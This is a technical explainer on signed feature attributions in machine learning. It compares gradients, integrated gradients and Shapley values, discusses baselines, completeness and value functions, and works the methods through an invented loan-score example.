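# Signed attributions: explaining a model's output by the positive and negative contributions of its inputs

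## What a signed attribution is

A signed attribution is a number that measures how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's outputs. The number is positive if the input raised the output and negative if the input lowered it. For example, in a model that predicts daily bike rentals from the weather, the attribution of wind speed is the amount by which that day's wind raised or lowered the predicted number of rentals (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025, *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*). For images, analysts usually draw the attributions as a heatmap. In the colour scheme described in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), red pixels raise the output and blue pixels lower it. Some other heatmaps plot only absolute values, so readers can't tell evidence for a prediction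 from evidence against it.

Attributions belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network or a large collection of decision trees is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so analysts use a simpler description, such as a list of signed numbers. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute this list. Some take gradients, some average over combinations of inputs (Shapley values), some fit a small model to the large one's behaviour near a single case, and some pass the output back through a network layer by layer.

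### The number being explained

We treat the model as a function f that takes n features, x₁ to xₙ, and returns one number, the target score. A feature is whatever unit the analyst wants to give an attribution to, such as a table column, a pixel, a word piece or a sentence. An attribution method produces one number for each feature, φ₁ to φₙ, and these numbers hold only for the given input and target score.

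Most classifiers output one number per class, and a language model outputs one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The analyst has to pick one to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, uses the logit of a chosen class. A logit is the unnormalised score that the model gives a class or token before the softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits, so a class's probability depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own.

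A feature's attribution can change sign depending on whether it explains a class's logit or its probability. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature which weakly raises a class's logit can receive a negative attribution for that class's probability. Suppose a classifier has two classes, dog and fox, whose logits are both 0 when the picture shows no pointed ears, and pointed ears raise the dog logit by 1 and the fox logit by 2. Their attribution for the dog logit is +1, but the dog probability falls from 0.50 to about 0.27, so their attribution for the dog probability is about −0.23. Both numbers are correct, and a reader needs to know the target score to interpret either one.

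### Baselines and completeness

Measuring a contribution also requires a point of comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a reference input called the baseline. They appeal to the way people assign blame, by imagining what would have happened without the suspected cause. Models generally cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to supply a value to represent its absence. The baseline might be a black picture or a blurred copy for an image, a vector of zeros for text, or the average of each column for a table. Some methods average over a set of reference inputs. Below, bᵢ is the baseline value of feature i.

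Many methods satisfy a property called completeness:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(input) − f(baseline)

The attributions add up to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline, a property called completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, hold that this property gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. An attribution of +3 credits the feature with raising the score by 3 units from the baseline, and an attribution of −3 credits it with lowering the score by 3 units. Sundararajan and colleagues more modestly describe completeness as a sanity check on the accounting. They consider it most useful when people use the score as a quantity rather than just to find the top label, as when an insurer sets a premium from someone's credit features.

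The modest description seems safer, because completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. If a method satisfies completeness, so does a second method that adds 100 to one feature's attribution and subtracts 100 from another's. In a model with two features, the two methods could give each feature opposite signs.

### Single predictions, datasets and access to the model

Attributions of this kind explain one prediction. Ranking features over a whole dataset is a different job. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretability, calls methods local when they explain individual predictions and global when they focus on datasets. One global measure in Sarpong and Commey's survey, SAGE, divides up the model's predictive performance: a feature scores highly if the model would predict much worse without it. That says nothing about direction. A feature that raises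 the score of half the applicants and lowers the score of the rest could come top of such a ranking. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for the effect of a tiny change to the input and "global" for a contribution measured from a baseline, and both of these concern a single prediction.)

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs on inputs that the analyst chooses. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, an older chapter of the same textbook, defines such methods as unable to use weights or structural information. A model-specific method uses internals such as gradients, weights or the branching of a decision tree, and one reason to use them is speed. For example, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both compute Shapley values. KernelSHAP queries the model as a black box and in practice estimates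 the values from a sample of queries, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute them exactly and quickly. If both treat absent features in the same way, the values they target have the same meaning, and the methods differ only in the access and computation they require.

### The linear case

There is one class of models for which the methods have little to disagree about. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results:

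f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The natural attribution for feature i is its weight times its distance from the baseline:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

The constant w₀ drops out because it is the same at the input and at the baseline. Butler and colleagues call this the canonical definition, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that it follows from a few conditions. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, gives zero to any feature that doesn't affect the model's output, and attributes a sum of models by adding its attributions for each. A linear model is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ, each of which depends on one feature. For each term, the other features get zero, so by completeness feature i must receive the entire change, wᵢxᵢ − wᵢbᵢ. Adding the attributions for all the terms gives the formula.

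If the baseline is each feature's average, the formula becomes the one Lundberg and Lee derive for Shapley values in linear models with independent features. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), Štrumbelj and Kononenko call the same quantity the situational importance of a feature's value. Each feature's attributions average to exactly zero over the dataset, so a global ranking of features has to average the magnitudes of the attributions or use some other measure.

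Ancona and colleagues illustrate the linear case with a model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then against a baseline of zero, the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. The second investment is therefore the better place for new money, although the first produced most of the total.

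Every attribution in that comparison is positive, but a different baseline can change this. If the same investor is compared with someone who put $120,000 into the first investment and $500 into the second, the attributions become −$21,000 and +$5,000. The first investment's weight is still positive, but its attribution is negative because the investor put less into it than the other person did.

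In a linear model, if a feature is above its baseline and has a positive weight, its positive attribution can be read in several ways, all of them correct. Any increase in the feature, small or large, would raise the score. The feature has raised the score relative to the baseline, and resetting it to the baseline would lower the score by exactly its attribution. None of this depends on the other features. If a feature is below its baseline, its weight and attribution have opposite signs, but either sign can still be worked out from the other. Even in a linear model, the sign of an attribution doesn't show whether the feature is evidence for anything outside the model.

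### Why the readings come apart

A nonlinear model has no fixed weight for each feature. The nearest equivalent is the slope, the partial derivative of the target score with respect to one feature at the input, which gives the effect of a very small change in that feature. The slope can vary between the baseline and the input, so its value at the input may be a poor guide to how the score changed between them.

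One cause is curvature. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature model, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but the slope at the input is 0. In a model that rises and then falls, the slope could be negative even though the feature has raised the output. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) criticizes heatmaps that treat a negative gradient as a negative contribution, because the convention had no known formal justification and the sign can depend on the size of the perturbation the method uses.

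The other cause is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Butler and colleagues use the example f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁x₂. The slope for x₁ is 3x₂, so increasing x₁ raises the output when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. Features can interact in the model without being correlated in the data. In the bike-rental case, wind might matter more to the model on cold days, and part of the forecast would then be due to wind and temperature jointly. A method can still compute one number for each feature, but a reader cannot tell from those numbers alone that the two interact.

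Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the gap between an attribution and the linear formula, the slope times the distance from the baseline, for features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound applies to methods that meet the three conditions above and whose attributions change only gradually as the model changes. It is L·n·M/2, where L measures how sensitive the method is to changes in the model, n is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature. If the model has no curvature, the bound is zero and the attribution equals the linear formula. With thousands of pixels and a sharply curved network, the bound is probably too loose to guarantee the sign of any single attribution.

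### A loan score with two features

An invented loan score, small enough to check by hand, has both curvature and interaction:

f(a, b) = 6a − a² − ab

Here a is the applicant's number of open accounts and b is the number of missed payments. (Without an index, b always means missed payments, not a baseline value.) Because of the squared term, the effect of one more account depends on how many the applicant already has. The product term is an interaction. Each missed payment lowers the score by one point for every open account. Both features are counts, but the formula also accepts fractions, which methods based on slopes require.

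The applicant has four open accounts and one missed payment. The baseline is (0, 0), someone with no open accounts and no missed payments. Each of the two features can take the applicant's value or the baseline value, which gives four combinations.

| Open accounts (a) | Missed payments (b) | Score f(a, b) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the baseline |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | the applicant's accounts only |
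| 0 | 1 | 0 | the applicant's missed payment only |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | the applicant |

By completeness, the two attributions must add up to 4 − 0 = 4, but how to split the 4 between them is unclear. If we start from the baseline and add the accounts first, the score rises by 8, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by 4. If we add the missed payment first, the score doesn't change, and adding the accounts then raises it by 4. Lundberg and Lee point out that order matters in this way when a model is non-linear. Working backwards from the applicant doesn't settle the split either. Resetting only the accounts lowers the score by 4 and resetting only the missed payment raises it by 4, which suggests attributions of +4 and −4. These add up to 0, but resetting both inputs lowers the score by 4, so no pair of attributions can match all three resets. Ancona and colleagues prove the general version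 for the methods they study: the attributions match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly.

The combination (0, 1) is also slightly unusual, since it describes a person with a missed payment and no open account. Such people exist, because accounts get closed, but a lender's records may include few of them, and a model fitted to those records would then have had little data on them to learn from. Several methods still use the model's score for this combination.

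### Three questions about a plus sign

Suppose that a method gives the applicant's open accounts a positive attribution. A reader might take the plus sign as a "yes" to any of these questions:

1. Would a little more of this feature raise the score? This concerns a small change from where the applicant stands now. The investor deciding where to put the next dollar has a question of this type.
2. Did this feature raise the score compared with the baseline? This concerns the whole distance from zero accounts to four, and the answer may depend on the baseline and on how the method deals with interaction.
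3. Is this feature evidence for the outcome in the world? The outcome here is repayment, so the question is about borrowers and not about the formula. It is also distinct from asking whether opening accounts makes people repay. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these become causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

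## Gradients and integrated gradients

A reader who wants to know whether a little more of a feature would raise the score can look at the slope. For the loan score f(a, b) = 6a − a² − ab, the slopes are

∂f/∂a = 6 − 2a − b

∂f/∂b = −a

At the applicant's values, a = 4 and b = 1, the partial derivatives are −3 and −4. For small increases, the score therefore falls at a rate of 3 points per open account and 4 points per missed payment. Adding one whole account lowers the score by 4 points, to f(5, 1) = 0, rather than by the 3 points expected from the slope, because the slope is exact only for very small changes.

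The list of all the slopes is called the gradient. Neural-network software computes it in one backward pass through the network, so it is among the quickest things an analyst can calculate. For images, a picture of the slopes is usually called a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey define saliency in two ways, one that keeps the sign and one that takes the absolute value.

The slopes of a deep network can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs. The SmoothGrad method averages the slopes over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed slopes is exactly the slope of a smoothed version of the model. Many implementations take absolute values before averaging, and their result isn't the slope of any smoothed model.

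### Gradient times input

A slope is a rate, so its size depends on the feature's units. If a lender records income in cents instead of dollars, the slope for income shrinks by a factor of 100. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value cancels the units:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, gradient times input is the weight times the value, which is the correct attribution against a baseline of zero. For the loan applicant, it gives 4 × (−3) = −12 for open accounts and 1 × (−4) = −4 for the missed payment. These sum to −16, although the applicant scores 4 points more than someone with no accounts and no missed payments. The method applies the gradient at four accounts to all four, even though the first few raised the score. In effect, it extends the tangent at the applicant back to (0, 0), where the tangent gives a score of 20 instead of 0.

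Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, classify this as a method with an implicit baseline, because the analyst never chooses the zero. If the analyst first subtracts each column's average, as is common before training, zero represents the average. If the average borrower has five accounts, the applicant's value becomes −1, the slope stays at −3, and the attribution changes from −12 to +3, even though the model behaves the same way.

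### Saturation

A slope can also be zero for a feature that mattered a lot, as in the one-feature model from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0). The max is a ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 2 the ReLU's input is −1, so it outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if x changes slightly. The unit has saturated, so the slope and gradient times input are both 0, although the feature raised the output by 1. Similarly, when a class probability is close to 1, the softmax is almost flat and every feature's slope is close to 0.

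Sundararajan and colleagues consider this fault disqualifying. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Gradients fail this requirement, and they say this makes gradient heatmaps focus on irrelevant features in practice.

### Integrating along a path

Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to measure the slope all the way from the baseline to the input and take the average. Let p(t) be the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line, so that feature i has the value bᵢ + t(xᵢ − bᵢ). The attribution is the feature's distance from its baseline times its average slope:

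φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(p(t)) dt

For the loan applicant and the baseline (0, 0), the calculation runs as follows.

1. The path is a = 4t and b = t, with t going from 0 to 1.
2. Along it, the slope for accounts is 6 − 2(4t) − t = 6 − 9t, and the slope for missed payments is −4t.
3. The average of 6 − 9t is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The average of −4t is −2.
4. Multiplying by the distances, 4 and 1, gives +6 for open accounts and −2 for the missed payment.

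These attributions add up to 4, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The slope for accounts starts at +6, crosses zero two thirds of the way along the path and ends at −3, so accounts get a positive attribution even though one more would lower the applicant's score. The saturated unit also gets the correct attribution of 1, because its slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, an average of ½, and the distance is 2.

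The proof of completeness takes two lines. Write g(t) = f(p(t)) for the score along the path. The chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus give

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(p(t))

f(input) − f(baseline) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = Σᵢ φᵢ

The proof requires slopes to exist almost everywhere on the path. ReLU networks usually meet this condition, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give max(x₁, x₂) as an exception. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), its slopes are undefined at every point on the path.

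The formula implies that if a feature is above its baseline and its slope is positive along the whole path, its attribution is positive. If the slope changes sign along the path, as it does for the accounts, the attribution's sign depends on whether the positive or negative stretches contribute more to the integral.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is off. Their formula uses the slope at the far end of each step. On the loan score, 20 steps give attributions of +5.1 and −2.1, which total 3.0 instead of 4, and 100 steps give a total of 3.8. Using the slope at the middle of each step would give the exact answer here even with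 one step, because the slopes change linearly. With one step and a baseline of zero, their formula is gradient times input.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, with a black image as the baseline. The insides of lesions received negative attributions and the edges positive ones, and the paper concludes that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The negative attributions mean that, as the whole picture was brightened from black to its actual colours, the change in those pixels lowered this grade. They don't mean that the network takes the inside of a lesion as a sign of health in general.

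### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Any number of formulas satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defended theirs with a list of axioms, properties that an attribution method ought to have. Besides completeness and the requirement that slopes fail, the list contains two conditions that the previous section used for the linear case, under the names dummy (zero for a feature that doesn't affect the output) and linearity (attributions add when models are added). Two more are new:

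- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their weights.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Integrated gradients satisfies all of these. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that no other method of its kind does. They argued that only path methods, which integrate slopes along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

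Both halves of the argument turned out to be wrong. The claim about path methods came from a theorem about sharing a project's costs among its participants. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) questioned whether the theorem carries over to machine learning and gave counterexamples. Lerma and Lucas (2021) found other paths that preserve symmetry. Those paths are straight when two features have the same input value and the same baseline value, which is the only case the symmetry axiom covers, and bend otherwise.

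In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom leaves only path methods in which no feature reverses direction along the path, and averages of such methods. Shapley values are one of these averages. To single out integrated gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also require one path instead of an average, symmetry preservation, and attributions that don't depend on units, so that a temperature gets the same attribution in Fahrenheit as in Celsius.

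They prove three more characterisations from other sets of axioms. One starts from products of powers of the features, measured from the baseline. Integrated gradients divides each such term among its features in proportion to their exponents, and it is the only method that does this and also behaves continuously when polynomials approximate a smooth model. This rule gives a way to check the loan result. For the applicant, the terms 6a and −a² contribute +24 and −16, and both go entirely to the accounts. The term −ab contributes −4, which is split equally between the two features. The totals are 24 − 16 − 2 = +6 for the accounts and −2 for the other feature.

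The new theorems establish that the method is unique, but only for someone who accepts one of the sets of axioms. It isn't obvious that exponents should determine which inputs get credit, or that an attribution should come from a single path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is one best method. Their axiom about signs also doesn't apply to the loan score, because missed payments lower the score.

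### From word vectors to one number per token

A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a long vector of numbers that it learned in training. The gradient then has one slope for every number in the vector, and the analyst has to reduce these to a single score for the token. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common reductions. Take an invented token with the embedding (2, −1) and slopes of 1 and −3:

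| Reduction | Calculation | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| Norm (length) of the slopes | √(1² + 3²) | 3.2 |
| Sum of the slopes | 1 − 3 | −2 |
| Dot product of embedding and slopes | 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−3) | +5 |

The gradient's norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the score. The sum of the gradient's entries has a sign, but it describes what would happen if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which corresponds to no particular change of wording. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is gradient times input, summed over the embedding. It estimates how much the token changes the score compared with a vector of zeros, with a positive value for an increase and a negative value for a decrease.

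Published token scores differ in whether they have a sign. The saliency scores in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) use the mean of the absolute slopes or the norm, so they cannot be negative. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) treats each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Input times gradient then has one non-zero entry per token. Any norm turns that entry into its absolute value, but the analyst can instead use the entry itself and keep its sign. For integrated gradients, *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the usual practice of summing each token's attributions over the embedding dimensions, which preserves both the sign and completeness.

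Text also needs a baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros. No word has that embedding, but they argue that training gives unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They used this baseline to compute attributions for a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. The phrase "how many" counted towards a numeric answer, as it should, but the network had also learned to associate the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

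*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares the zero vector with three alternatives: the embedding of the mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word), the embedding of the padding token, and the average of all the embeddings. It also describes Sequential IG, a variant in which the baseline for each word is the same sentence with only that word masked. By completeness, the attributions over that word's embedding add up to the effect of unmasking it. As with the one-at-a-time resets of the loan applicant, the scores of different words need not add up to the total change.

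A sentence can't contain slightly more of a word, whichever baseline is used. A token's positive attribution can be read as a comparison with the baseline, but it has no everyday interpretation as the effect of a small change.

### The choice of path

The main objection to integrated gradients is that the straight line passes through inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The halfway point for the loan applicant has two accounts and half a missed payment. The point halfway between a word's vector and the zero vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Training does little to constrain the model's slopes at such points, yet the average gives them the same weight as the slopes at real inputs.

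The path matters even when the model behaves sensibly everywhere. Take a different borrower, with five accounts and two missed payments, whose score is −5. Each of these paths starts from (0, 0):

| Path | Open accounts | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts first, then missed payments | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| Straight line | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Missed payments first, then accounts | −5 | 0 | −5 |

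All three attributions are complete, but they differ on whether the accounts helped, hurt or did nothing. They differ less for the original applicant, whose accounts get between +4 and +8 on any path that doesn't double back. The positive sign therefore doesn't depend on using the straight line. An analyst could run the same check on other models by trying a few paths.

A zero attribution can mislead in the same way. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input. Yet resetting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Shapley values split the credit evenly, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

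Several methods use a path other than the straight line. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients to choose its path step by step, avoiding troublesome regions. Sarpong and Commey point out that it keeps completeness but gives up symmetry preservation. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred picture and gradually sharpens it. Blurred photographs are more natural than dimmed ones, but the attributions no longer divide neatly among the original pixels. For text, Discretized Integrated Gradients follows a nonlinear path, on the grounds that points on a straight line between embeddings don't represent text.

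Expected gradients keeps the straight-line path but averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. The attributions then sum to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines. They no longer depend on a single arbitrary baseline, such as a black image, which always gives black pixels an attribution of zero. Averaging only partly answers the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because the points on a straight line between two real photographs are blends of the two. All of these path methods satisfy completeness, so that property can't be used to decide which is best.

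### A test on a system with known equations

For most models, nobody has an independent standard for checking slopes or attributions. Higgs and colleagues built one for the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that describe a simplified convecting fluid and are a standard example of chaos. The system's state is three numbers, x, y and z, and it traces a two-lobed shape over time. They trained a small network to forecast the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999 on held-out data).

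Because the equations are known, they calculated the true slopes of the future state with respect to the present one without using the network. They then used these slopes in the formulas for gradient times input and integrated gradients. This gave three references, one for each kind of question. They compared the network's explanations with the references at 500 points for every pair of input and output, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values when comparing signs.

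Methods got the sign right in 90 to 100% of cases when compared with the reference of their own kind, but in only 65 to 76% when compared with a reference of another kind. Guessing would give about 50%. Agreement on size fell further, from correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 down to between 0.19 and 0.33. These figures leave out one variant of layer-by-layer propagation, which did worse. Someone who read a slope as a contribution, or the reverse, would therefore have got the sign wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Higgs and colleagues attribute the remaining agreement to signs that the Lorenz equations fix for all three references. That explanation seems incomplete, because multiplying a slope by a negative input reverses its sign, and x and y are negative on one of the lobes.

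Within each kind, the reference uses the same formula as the method being tested, so a high score mainly shows that the network had learned the right slopes. It doesn't show that the formula is the right definition of a contribution.

The network's explanations matched the references best in the unstable region between the lobes, where its forecasts were worst, and poorly on the stable lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors don't grow much on the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. The computed slopes described the network exactly, but on the lobes they were a poor guide to the fluid. Higgs and colleagues cite a similar case from real weather forecasting. Tian and colleagues (2026) computed exact slopes for the machine-learned model GraphCast and found that it overestimated the effect of moisture tenfold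 compared with a conventional physical model.

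## Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from moving the features from the baseline to the input one at a time, whereas integrated gradients moves them all together. Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in 1953 to divide the earnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In an attribution, the features are the players and the change in the target score is the amount to divide. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the features to their input values in some order, and records how much each switch changes the score. That change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change over all orders.

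The loan applicant, with four open accounts and one missed payment, has two features and therefore two orders:

| Order | Open accounts | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts first | 8 − 0 = +8 | 4 − 8 = −4 | 4 |
| Missed payment first | 4 − 0 = +4 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 |
| Average | +6 | −2 | 4 |

With more features, many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present. Then

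φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when S contains only one of them.

If adding a feature raises the score in every combination, its Shapley value is positive. If adding it raises the score in some combinations and lowers the score in others, the sign depends on the weighted average of these changes. A value of zero can mean that the feature never changed the score, or that large increases and decreases cancelled out.

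### Why the axioms leave one formula

Shapley defended the formula by proving that it is the only one to satisfy four axioms. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, state them as follows:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the total payoff. This is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal attributions.
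- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each game.

The proof starts with a game that has value 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies and get zero, while those inside are interchangeable and so share the 1 equally. Any game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of games like this, so additivity determines all its attributions. The loan game is 8 times the game whose group is the accounts alone, minus 4 times the game whose group is both features. The accounts therefore get 8 − 2 = 6 and the missed payment gets −2.

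When a model returns several numbers at once, analysts normally compute a separate set of Shapley values for each. Until recently it wasn't clear whether this was necessary or only a convention. Biccari and colleagues use the same argument to prove that the axioms require it. If a game's payoff is zero in every output except output 1, the members of the group get equal shares of zero in the other outputs, so output 1 can't affect the attributions for output 2.

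A feature therefore has no single sign for the prediction as a whole. In one of their examples, a model predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk from blood and clinical measurements. A blood lipid could have a positive attribution for age and a negative one for risk, and no rule that obeys the axioms can merge the two. For class probabilities, additivity also implies that each feature's attributions sum to zero over the classes, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A feature with a positive attribution for one class must therefore have a negative attribution for at least one other.

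The theorem holds only when the axioms are applied directly to the list of outputs. One can still mix the outputs by first combining them into a weighted total or by giving up additivity. Biccari and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Where Shapley values and integrated gradients differ

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ on a polynomial like the loan score only in how they divide the product terms. Integrated gradients divides each product among its variables in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally. In −ab both exponents are 1, so the two methods give the same split.

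Shapley values and integrated gradients differ on f(x, y) = x²y, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The score is zero unless both features are present, so each feature adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input. At the point (t, t) the slopes are 2t² and t², so the attributions are (2/3, 1/3).

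The sign can also differ. For f(x, y) = 6x²y − 7xy at the same input, x gets 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 from integrated gradients and 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from Shapley values. The methods differ only in how they divide the interaction terms between x and y.

Shapley values don't use gradients, so they can explain models that integrated gradients can't, such as decision trees. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an analyst can still switch features on and off and see how the score changes.

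### What an absent feature does

The axioms determine the attributions only after we define the value function v(S), which specifies what replaces the absent features. So far we have replaced them with values from a single baseline. A common alternative is to fill them in from each of several reference rows in turn and average the scores.

This can reverse the sign of an attribution for the loan score. Suppose one reference person has no accounts and no missed payments, and the other is the previous section's borrower, with five accounts, two missed payments and a score of −5. Against the first person, the applicant's attributions are +6 for the accounts and −2 for the missed payment. Against the second, both are +4.5, because the applicant has fewer accounts and fewer missed payments. The averages are +5.25 for the accounts and +1.25 for the missed payment. The missed payment now has a positive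 attribution because one missed payment is better than two.

The two ways of using reference data treat correlated features differently. Independent replacement, which Sarpong and Commey call the interventional value function, draws values for the absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. The conditional value function averages the score only over cases that match the input on the present features. The two functions are equal when the features are independent.

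Take the model f(x, y) = x, where y is an exact copy of x that the model ignores. Both features have a mean of 0 in the data, and the input is (1, 1).

| Features present | v, independent replacement | v, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| x and y | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions of x and y | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Independent replacement draws x without regard to y, so the average score stays at 0 when we learn that y = 1. Under conditioning, y = 1 implies x = 1, so the average score is 1 and y gets half the credit even though the model ignores it.

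Conditioning can also turn a negative attribution positive. Suppose the model is f(x, y) = 2x − y, with the same data and input. Independent replacement gives +2 for x and −1 for y. Under conditioning, the value of either feature determines the other, so v is 1 for every non-empty set and both features get +1/2, even though raising y alone always lowers the model's output.

### Which value function is right

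Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent replacement on causal grounds. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into the model. Income and spending may be correlated in the world, but anyone running the model can change one input without changing the other. An attribution of the model's output concerns those inputs, so a feature that the model ignores should get zero.

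Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to conditioning, partly because of how it behaves on sparse data. Suppose an analyst estimates each conditional average from the rows that match the input exactly on the features in S, and no other row shares any of the input's values. Then v(S) equals the input's own score for every non-empty S, so all the features get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Practical estimators avoid this by smoothing over nearby rows, but the result depends on the smoothing. Sundararajan and Najmi favour a single explicit baseline.

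The argument for conditioning is that independent replacement relies on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur, such as x = 1 with y = 0 when y is a copy of x. In that example, the models f = x and g = y give the same output on every input that does occur, but independent replacement gives all the credit to x in f and to y in g. Conditioning gives half to each in both models. Biccari and colleagues prove more generally that if two models' outputs differ by at most ε on the data, their conditional Shapley values differ by at most 2ε. A conditional value further than 2ε from zero therefore has the same sign in both models. With independent replacement, agreement on the data doesn't guarantee this.

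*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application. In its credit scoring example, the explanation should be true to the model, since an applicant wants to know what the lender's formula responds to. Its example of when to be true to the data is biological discovery. If two genes carry the same signal and the model uses only one, a biologist may still want to know about both.

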